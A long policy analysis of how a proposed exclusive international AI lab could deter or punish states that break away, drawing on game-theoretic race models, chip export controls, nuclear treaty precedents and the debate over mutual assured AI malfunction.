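Surveys could show whether people in non-member countries would accept a lab's authority. Landemore describes how Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and how Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in a week, mainly about how they used AI and what they hoped to do with it. Research on this scale is practical, but neither project was about a joint lab, and Anthropic's users are not representative of their countries' populations.

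A better study would draw representative samples in countries such as India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Kenya. Everyone would read about the same limit on training, but at random they would be told that it came from the nine founders, from a lab with American votes capped at 40%, from the Security Council, or from a treaty that stopped the founders too. They would then say whether their government should obey. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two versions, researchers need roughly

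16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

people for each, where p is the average level of support. With p at 50% and d at five percentage points, that is 1,600 people per version, or 6,400 in each country. The researchers should also vary how much money each country would receive. If support followed the money and hardly depended on who made the rule, the founders would have learnt that they could buy compliance but had not earned authority.

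Governments are harder to survey, because officials may praise the lab to stay on good terms with Washington. Their reaction to a decision against them would be more informative. Before founding the lab, the organisers could invite officials from a dozen non-member countries to a rehearsal and split them into groups. In each group, a mock lab would cut the threshold from 10^27 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP and refuse permission for a project that one of the countries wants. Half of the groups would receive only the decision, and the other half would also get the evidence and a chance to appeal to a tribunal. If the losing side complied more often when it had the evidence and could appeal, the organisers would know to include both in the treaty. If it refused either way, they would have to rely on benefits and penalties.

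## When a state gains by breaking away

A government that rejects the lab's authority may still follow its rules if breaking them would leave it worse off. What a rule-breaker stands to lose depends on its relationship to the lab. A member that secretly trains a forbidden model elsewhere keeps its seat, its profits and its access to the lab's research. A member that leaves openly gives these up but no longer has to hide. A state that never joined breaks no promise and, under Forethought's plan, risks only its good standing. A company or group of researchers could also move to a country outside the agreement. Because the treaty binds governments, the move might not breach it unless their home country had promised to prevent it.

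### What a breakaway programme starts with

| Who breaks away | Staff | Knowledge | Chips | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member cheating in secret | Its own researchers, some of whom work at the lab | Current, and still growing | Only what it can hide | Staying hidden |
| Member leaving openly | The same people, once they come home | Current on the day it leaves | Everything on its territory | The others can react at once |
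| State that never joined | Its own | Published work, plus whatever it copies or steals | Home-made, stockpiled or smuggled | It starts behind |
| Company or researchers moving abroad | A small expert team | Detailed, and perhaps stolen weights | Almost none | Finding a host with chips and power |

A member that leaves openly is the best equipped to develop AI on its own. If Germany left the joint lab that Forethought describes, it could recall its engineers and keep any of the lab's chips located in Germany. Forethought suggests that allies could push the United States into a joint project by threatening to build an "Airbus for AGI" or to sell model weights to China. An unhappy ally could make the same threats after joining.

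Researchers who move abroad know which methods worked and which failed, and this knowledge can save a new programme months of experiments. But they depend on a host government that can supply tens of thousands of chips. Penalties therefore have to deter the host, which would suffer most of them while sharing the gains.

All four could start from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago the best closed models had reached the same scores as open ones. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months for the first part of 2026. The gap is wider in hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.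 Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute found a gap of four to seven months.

These models also needed far less computation than Forethought's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-5. The two models score almost the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability. About 170 training runs of that size would fit into 10^27 FLOP. A breakaway programme could download such a model and use all its own chips to improve it, or use the model to attack the lab's computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

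The gap would probably widen once an exclusive lab existed, because the measurements compare released models and the lab would keep its best ones to itself. If China joined, Moonshot would need permission for any training run above the threshold, so new open-weight models would stop getting much larger. If China stayed out, Moonshot could keep releasing better models, giving anyone planning to break away a better starting point every few months.

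### The condition for deterrence

Let success be worth S to a government, being stopped X, and complying V. If the chance of being stopped is q, breaking away is worth on average

(1 − q) × S + q × X.

This is more than V, so breaking away pays, unless

q ≥ (S − V) ÷ (S − X).

If, for illustration, S = 100, V = 40 and X = 0, the other states must be able to stop 60% of attempts to break away. If they share more of the lab's benefits and V rises to 70, they need to stop only 30%. They could get the same result with V still at 40 by making failure worse, lowering X to −100. Sharing more of the benefits can therefore partly replace inspection.

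A secret programme is less likely to be stopped than found. If inspectors have an 80% chance of finding it in time, governments have an 80% chance of agreeing on a response, and the response has an 80% chance of working, the chance of stopping it (q) is only 51%. That would deter a government with a V of 70 but not one with a V of 40.

Punishment after the event normally helps too, because it makes success less attractive. If later sanctions would reduce the government's gain from success by 30, S falls to 70 and the required q falls to 43%. But a government with a decisive lead in AI might be able to ignore sanctions or disable the countries that imposed them. In that case, the lab's members can rely only on what they do before the government succeeds.

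Members are still at risk when the condition is met, because a government may try to break away if it misjudges the odds or values success more than the others assumed. At q = 60%, it would have a 40% chance of succeeding.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds the same condition in an economic model of two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. In its main example, a secret advance that nobody answers is worth 3.2, mutual restraint is worth 2.5, and the race that follows if the other side finds out in time is worth 1.0. The chance of detection needed to deter a secret advance is therefore (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. At that level of detection, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time.

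### What models of technology races add

The condition treats S and q as fixed, but both change as a race develops. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the best-known race model in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises it. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

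Suppose one team's capability is 0.3 higher than its rival's, and losing, like a disaster, is worth nothing. The rival then has no reason to invest in safety. To stay ahead, the leader must limit its own safety level to about 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.05, the chance rises to 95%. A breakaway programme can therefore make the joint lab more dangerous by forcing it to hurry. The model can't show whether an agreement would prevent this, because the teams choose only once and never respond to each other.

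*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology over time and decide at each step whether to use what they have. A more powerful version is likelier to win but also likelier to cause a disaster that hits both states. Losing is worse for a state when the two are more hostile to each other, but a disaster is always worse than losing. A state that is far behind mostly waits, while a hostile state that is only a little behind takes more risks because it has no other way to win. The race becomes safer if that hostile state catches up. A former member that has quarrelled with the lab and knows most of its methods would fit the description of a hostile state slightly behind well.

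Better safety techniques can even make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, where enmity was low, both states always used their most powerful version if its risk of disaster was below about 17%, and both held back if it was above 20%. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, although further improvements would eventually reduce it. A lab that publishes its safety research, as outsiders could reasonably ask it to do, could therefore increase the danger.

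### Paying rivals with knowledge

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that sharing knowledge can raise V where money, the more obvious method, fails. In the paper's model, two states can do research each year, and the first to reach a breakthrough wins a lasting advantage. Before then, research brings smaller benefits but occasionally causes accidents that hurt both states. The leader can offer to share one older discovery for every new one it makes if the state behind stops its own research. If either breaks the bargain, they race from then on.

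If the leader pays the other state cash instead of sharing knowledge, its lead grows every year. Eventually the other state is too far behind to threaten to race, and the leader can stop paying. The other state can foresee this, so it has reason to resume its research while it still has a chance. The leader expects that and sees no point in paying at all. If the leader shares knowledge, the gap stays the same and the other state can still threaten to race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

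The benefits of good standing under Forethought's plan would not keep a country's AI nearly as capable as the lab's. India might also reasonably wonder why the founders would still be providing those benefits in ten years.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the knowledge bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the state behind prefers to race, and if it is three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing. The bargain can hold without any inspection of the state behind, but only under some assumptions, for example that the breakthrough is far off or that accidents would do serious harm.

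Stafford and Trager's historical case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a plain ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in 1968 only after the draft guaranteed them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have. However, Stafford and Trager also cite evidence that countries which receive civilian help are more likely to seek weapons. A lab that shared its older methods would run the same risk, since a breakaway programme could build on those methods.

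### How fast a rival could catch up

Gan separates the progress a rival makes through its own research from what it gains by learning from the leader. In the main example, a rival six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. It has less to learn as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped completely.

An exclusive lab would not have stopped, and on the same assumptions it could stay ahead of such a rival by using only 0.86% of its computing power to develop more capable models, compared with 50% at full speed. This is encouraging with regard to states that never joined, but a member that breaks away would start almost level with the lab. Computing power also matters. A rival six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up.

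Under a treaty that halts all development, the danger grows with time even if everyone complies. Computing power keeps increasing during the pause, so a secret programme started after two years would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to nearly 32 months.

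These figures, including the 81%, are estimates based on the AI Futures Project's rough judgments about how far behind a rival would be and how long it would take to catch up.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both keep it. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each wants to cooperate only if the other does. Inspectors in a prisoner's dilemma have to make cheating unprofitable, while in a stag hunt they only have to convince each side that the other is complying.

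Gan's payoffs can produce either situation. Each country gets 1 for surviving, plus 4 if it alone controls the technology or 2 if they share it. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from its payoff and holding back subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both comply, 20% if one breaks away and 40% if both do. A country's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both comply, and 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 if it alone breaks away. The table compares these payoffs with those of a country that believes one breakaway programme is as dangerous as two.

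| | 20% risk: other complies | 20% risk: other breaks away | 40% risk: other complies | 40% risk: other breaks away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Break away | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

At 20% the country is in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 34%, cheating on a partner that complies is worth less than complying, so at 40% the country is in a stag hunt. Even then, with these payoffs, it should comply only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its partner will.

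Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. A government has more reason to pause if it thinks losing control of AI would be worse, if the winner would gain less, or if it doubts that anyone can build superintelligence. But for some of the values they consider, the leader pauses while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. An exclusive lab that slowed down for safety could give a state behind it the same reason to race.

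Two economic models of competing companies give further reasons for caution, and Fudenberg and Koh, who developed both, think they may also apply to the United States and China. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), only racing is stable when the risk of catastrophe is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can last in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their newest AI models, because a cheat can build a longer lead before anyone responds. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent, and companies that distrust each other enough will race until disaster strikes even though both would rather stop. Faster monitoring can at first make this worse, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

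Some company leaders describe their situation as a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Favouring a pause is easy when nobody expects one, so these remarks are weak evidence of what either company would do.

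The opposite view is that fear of catastrophe doesn't change a state's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. A country that holds back from a nuclear first strike is likely to survive, so the horror of nuclear war is a reason to wait. But if a rival will build dangerous AI anyway, waiting doesn't make a country any safer, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a prisoner's dilemma more directly, by assuming that governments value their capability relative to a rival's and give no weight to safety.

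The disagreement is largely about whether one country's restraint reduces the danger. With an exclusive lab, that depends on how safe the lab is, because it would still be building advanced AI while its members held back. Suppose the country in the table believes that the lab is as dangerous as a breakaway programme, with a 40% chance of catastrophe either way. Complying is then worth only 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 = 1.6, less than the 2.2 from breaking away, and the country again faces a prisoner's dilemma. Other countries' fear of AI would help the lab only if it convinced them that it was much safer than their own programmes would be.

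### Would a joint lab calm China or provoke it?

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the right kind of lab removes the motive to race. A model can be copied at almost no cost, so if both countries always have the best one, neither can use it to dominate the other. Either country could still secretly build a better model and share an inferior one, so they propose making the joint lab the best in the world by merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one and giving it both governments' AI funding. The two countries would also split the chips that run the models about equally, because a model is of little use to a country that can run 10,000 times fewer copies than the other.

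This would certainly raise V for both countries. It would not necessarily lower S, because a secret programme could use everything the joint lab discovered and add its own discoveries. Whether that is worth doing depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. In Gan's example, an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a cheat would need a lead of about seven months or more. In an intelligence explosion, a few weeks might be enough, and the countries would then still have a motive to cheat. So Goldstein and Salib are probably right that their lab would weaken the motive to race, but the lab would remove that motive only if small leads don't matter.

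A US-led lab would be much less attractive to China if China were not a member. China would get only the benefits of good standing, including about 1% of the profits, and under Forethought's draft only members could buy frontier chips. If this made V only 20 on the scale used earlier, the founders would have to stop 80% of attempts, compared with 30% if V were 70. China would also have more to fear from coming second, since it would depend on the goodwill of a lab that the United States largely controlled. China's best open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier, so China would be close to the capable, hostile laggard that worries Stafford and colleagues. Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

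Supporters could reply that China is already racing, and that a well-funded lab might get so far ahead that China would give up. Stafford and Trager find that a state far enough behind does drop out, but one possible reason is that the smaller advances along the way aren't worth having for their own sake. AI is useful long before it is decisive, so China would have good reasons to continue its research even with little hope of winning.

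The reply is stronger on chips. Withholding them would make a Chinese programme slower and less likely to succeed, however motivated China was. A US-led lab would probably increase China's motive to run its own programme but reduce its chance of success, and it is unclear which effect would matter more.

China could reduce the problem by joining. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests letting rivals buy shares in an AI company, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom thinks this might make them somewhat less willing to race. China could in principle buy a similar stake in Forethought's lab, but the shares would raise V only if it believed the founders would still honour them after building AGI.

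### Payoffs and beliefs that nobody has measured

No one knows S, V or X for any real government, and Gan acknowledges having no evidence to guide the model's values for survival and control. Researchers could instead ask recently retired officials in Washington, Beijing and New Delhi to choose between a described package of benefits and a secret programme with a stated chance of being stopped. They would raise that chance until the official switched to the benefits. The chance at which the official switched would be the required q, so researchers would not need to estimate S, V or X separately. Retired officials may be more cautious than serving ones, but even a rough answer would show whether q is nearer 30% or 80%.

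Interviewers should also ask each official how likely a catastrophe would be if their own country built advanced AI alone, and how likely if a joint lab built it. The difference between the two answers matters most, because it shows whether the official thinks staying in the lab would make their country safer. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But public polls are weak evidence of what leaders believe, especially in China.

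Researchers could more easily study how much a rival depends on the leader's ideas. They could track the gap between open and closed models before and after leading companies restrict access to their systems or publish less. If the gap widened sharply, an exclusive lab could slow its rivals by keeping secrets. If it hardly changed, the rivals must be making most of their progress themselves.

A government could also test what departing researchers can do. It would give 30 engineers who had recently left frontier companies an open-weight model, 5,000 rented chips and six months to work in a secure building, without their former employers' code. If their model came close to the best closed models, the lab's members would have to worry about any country willing to host such a team. If it was a year behind, the members could concentrate on states with large numbers of chips.

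## What could be done to a state that breaks the agreement

To stop a state from training a forbidden model, other parties must find the breach, judge whether the evidence is good enough, and act, all before the training run ends. Proposals for joint labs often merge these steps, and a state accused of cheating will try to block whichever one it can.

### Finding, judging and acting

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that signatories check one another and deny AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to non-signatories and to signatories that don't comply. But the proposal gives nobody the job of deciding whether a signatory has complied. If the United States accused China of a secret training run and China denied it, every other member would have to decide for itself whether China had complied.

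Under Forethought's draft, enforcement needs two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52%, can block any measure against itself. The draft sets no penalty for members. It provides for votes on admitting a country and on a non-member's standing, but not on suspending or expelling a member. A member such as Germany, unlike a non-member such as India, would therefore not know what it stood to lose by training above the threshold. The lab could presumably devise a penalty under its general power to enforce its agreements, but it would have to do so during a crisis.

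The treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed procedure. A government that suspects another can demand an explanation within five days. It can then ask the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, to order an inspection. If the Council agrees, the suspected state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. This procedure is quick by diplomatic standards, but a data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours.

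The Council decides by consensus, so an inspection in China needs China's consent, and neither China nor the United States is likely to support a finding against itself. Yet any single party may take Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and normally a last resort, but the Council reviews it only afterwards. In a dispute between the United States and China, either country could therefore decide on its own that the other had broken the agreement, and act before any review.

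The treaty also presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. At two dollars per chip-hour, a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, which a large university could afford. Proportionality should rule out bombing a university, but each government would initially judge proportionality for itself. Only the treaty's parties promise not to treat a justified Protective Action as aggression, and many governments deny that self-defence covers threats that are not yet imminent.

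### Punishment without a veto

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activities with military potential. The plan is probably the closest historical precedent for an exclusive lab. Baruch wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the veto kept. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

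The two sides disagreed about inspections and about who should disarm first, as well as about the veto, so the plan might have failed even if it had allowed a veto. But the Soviet Union expected the others to outvote it, so it had good reason to keep a veto over its own punishment. China would be in the same position in Forethought's lab.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed so that a veto could not block the return of sanctions. The Security Council lifted its sanctions on condition that any participant in the deal could bring them back by complaining of a serious breach. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, a decision that any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025. The sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

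An exclusive lab could use a snapback for penalties it controls itself. For example, a standing panel of experts, with none from the accuser or the accused, could be required to report on the facts within a week. If it found a breach, the accused would lose access to the lab's models ten days later unless two-thirds of the other founders voted to stop the penalty. The founders would not need to assemble a majority in a hurry to impose it. But a snapback could not stop a host government that had already seized the computers.

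### Leaving instead of cheating

A state can also avoid punishment for a breach by leaving the agreement. Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors had found discrepancies in its declarations and asked to visit two undeclared sites. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, saying it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993.

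The International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea to the Security Council the following month. The Council imposed its main sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. By then North Korea had the weapons it wanted, and the sanctions did not make it give them up. The Council delayed partly because it had no good options. Even before North Korea had a bomb, using force was very risky because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul.

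Scher and colleagues borrow Article X's wording but require 12 months' notice. In that time, the departing state must hand over or disable its large clusters of chips and its chipmaking equipment, and it can still face Protective Actions after it leaves. They accept that these conditions are hard to enforce. A state that stopped cooperating would have time for three consecutive 100-day runs within the 12 months. They therefore mention stronger options, such as chips that need regular approval from several governments, or placing data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them.

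Forethought's draft has no withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, members of such a treaty may leave only if they originally intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave, and they must give at least 12 months' notice. A government that wanted to leave quickly would probably claim such a right without waiting for the legal question to be settled. The founders should agree in advance on what happens to a departing member's shares, its access to models, and the lab's chips on its territory.

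### Which penalties hurt whom

The table gives rough judgments about the possible responses, from mildest to most severe, to a state that could finish a forbidden run in about 100 days.

| Response | Whom it can hurt | Time to take effect | Cost to the enforcers | Is the threat believable against a nuclear-armed state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the lab's benefits | States that rely on its models or money | Minutes for models, years for profits | Low | Yes, but it is weak |
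| Exclusion from AI-related trade | States that trade a lot with members | Weeks to months | High if the target is China | Yes, if members can bear retaliation |
| Denial of chips and equipment | States that cannot make their own | Months to years | Lost sales | Yes, the United States already does it |
| General sanctions | Mainly smaller economies | Usually years | High | Yes, but they may not change its policy |
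| Sabotage | Programmes that spies or hackers can enter | Days, after long preparation | Retaliation in kind | Yes, especially if covert |
| Military strikes | Programmes in known buildings | Hours, once someone decides | Possibly war | Only in extreme cases |

Forethought's draft specifies the first two penalties, loss of profits and loss of access to the models. Losing profits would hurt most the countries least likely to build a rival lab. If the lab paid out a trillion dollars a year, Estonia would lose about 0.6% of its annual output, while China would lose about $10 billion, or about 0.05%. Losing access to the models might hurt China more, but it has good models of its own.

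The cost of excluding a state from AI-related trade depends on what counts as "AI-related". If companies use AI to design cars and medicines, the penalty could cover most trade and cost the enforcers more. When China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in 2025, some foreign carmakers had to halt production. Members would have to stockpile such goods before they could credibly threaten to cut off trade with China.

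### What chip controls have done to China

A ban on chip sales needs the cooperation of the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines to produce them. The founders in Forethought's draft include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan, which makes most of the chips. The lab's most important trade penalty would therefore depend on a government without a founder's vote. The penalty would also do less to deter non-members from training a forbidden model, because under the draft they already could not buy frontier chips.

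Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after three years of American export controls. That is about a tenth of the world's stock in April 2026. China would probably have many more without the controls.

The effect on Chinese models is harder to see. Moonshot's best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed models. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if American companies stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The controls have not kept China far from the frontier, but nobody knows how close it would be without them. Chinese companies have also had access to smuggled chips, rented chips and their rivals' published research. American policy has also been inconsistent. In 2025 Washington banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, then allowed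 them again, and in December it said it would also allow sales of the more powerful H200.

A stricter ban might work better, but it would affect only later models, because it would come too late to stop a run with the chips a state already had. If one organisation controlled all of China's two million H100-equivalents, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 15 days. If a country's stock would otherwise double every year, two years without new chips would leave it with a quarter of the chips it expected. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, those chips could by then train a model that would need nine times as much computation today. A ban on chips can therefore help an exclusive lab stay ahead, but it can't keep another state below a fixed level of capability. It also gives that state a reason to build its own chip industry, which makes the threat of another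 ban weaker.

### What happened to Iran

Iran has faced nearly all of these responses. The International Atomic Energy Agency found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, and the Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. Around 2010 a cyberweapon called Stuxnet, reportedly American and Israeli, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued to expand its programme. Wider American and European sanctions roughly halved its oil exports in 2012. The sanctions helped to produce a 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on enrichment, almost nine years after the Security Council first imposed them. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits.

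In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. The attacks did heavy damage, but inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The strikes did not settle the dispute, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a wider war against Iran. Copied model weights would be even harder to trace than uranium, so a strike on an AI project would have to come before the training run finished.

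Sabotage might delay the training run enough to avoid a strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes methods that include tampering with training data through well-placed or blackmailed insiders and attacking a data centre's cooling. If hackers crash the computers, engineers restart from the last saved copy of the weights and may lose only hours. If the hackers corrupt the data on day 10 and nobody notices until day 90, the engineers may lose 80 days. They might also mistake the damage for bad luck, since training is hard to predict even without interference. But the attackers need access beforehand, and a secret programme with a small staff and no internet connection is probably the hardest kind to infiltrate.

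Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its experience is a poor guide to what other states would dare to do to China or the United States. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with a huge AI-driven military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Bombing one data centre is a much smaller attack than an invasion, and the victim might decide not to risk nuclear war over it. But the attacker would have to be confident that the victim would recognise that the strike was limited.

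Some people think governments should take that risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in 2023 that members of an AI treaty should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites his proposal and says a key assumption behind such threats is that there is some stage of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

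### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the threat of sabotage already restrains the great powers, even without a treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. The rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks and, if necessary, missiles.

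Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims, using the example of China sabotaging an American project. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if the copies made overall progress only ten times faster, the United States could fit a decade of AI development into a year. China would also be in danger if the United States lost control of the resulting AI.

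Fearon doubts that superintelligence would give anyone such dominance. An attack meant to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons could not be tested under real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems from networks. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same volume, points out that governments act on their beliefs about AI, so a mistaken fear could still provoke an attack. Wildeford and Delaney object that the United States and China are only months apart, so neither may ever gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a country that automated AI research could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70%.

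The second claim is that China would respond with attacks that delay the American project by at least six months. Large data centres are easy targets, and building them underground would take three to five times as long. But China would need to know when to attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that AI progress has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack. The United States could advance in steps that were each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a red line, and argue that vague threats can also deter. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

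In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that governments can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm, as American officials did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Governments may also mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these risks, and that MAIM would reduce them by encouraging inspections and clear warnings. The risks do exist without MAIM, but a government committed to sabotage is more likely to attack because of a mistaken estimate. Delaney puts the probability of the second claim at about 60%.

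The third claim is that the United States would back down. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that giving up a project leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the deterrence condition holds only when sabotage is certain to succeed. If sabotage also wrecks expensive data centres, being stopped is worse than complying, and the required chance of successful sabotage falls. For example, if completing the project is worth 100, complying 40 and being stopped 20, it falls to 75%, which is still high.

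Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a determined government, which would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a good reason to expect the threat to delay such a government, but a weaker reason to expect the government to show restraint. Delaney thinks the American public would much prefer a negotiated slowdown to a world war, but that hawks might see compromise as weakness. His estimate for the third claim is again about 60%.

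Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. These are one person's guesses. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. Sabotage is therefore plausible enough for the founders of a joint lab to plan for, but relying on it as their main means of enforcement would be reckless.

The threat could also become more dangerous with time. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), sabotage can keep the peace only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can disrupt them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI may improve surveillance and computer security so much that covert sabotage stops working. Governments would then have to either threaten missile strikes or make no threat at all, with no milder way to show they were serious.

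### Whether the lab itself would be a target

Shared ownership would not protect a lab from this logic. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "CERN for AI" as a variant of the monopoly strategy. They object to an American superintelligence project because satellites could easily find it, missiles could destroy it, and China would not wait for it to succeed. If China stayed out of Forethought's lab, it would have the same reasons to attack that lab. Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States tried to build AGI alone. If such threats could push the United States into a joint lab, countries outside the lab could use them against it too.

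Another treaty could authorise an attack on the lab. China and Russia might have signed the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, while the lab's founders had not. If the lab then did a training run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the agreement's limit, China and Russia could cite the agreement to justify Protective Actions against the lab.

Bringing China into a joint lab would remove the most obvious attacker, if China trusted that it would get the same models as the United States. Russia might still feel threatened, and Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason than China to sabotage a leading project because it can't otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal their models.

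Dividing the lab's data centres among the founders would make missile strikes less attractive. An attack on a site in Canada or Germany would be an attack on NATO, and an attack on a site in Japan would be an attack on another American ally. Spreading the data centres out would do less to prevent covert sabotage, because the attacker could choose the site with the weakest security. Employing staff from nine countries would also give a foreign spy more people to recruit.

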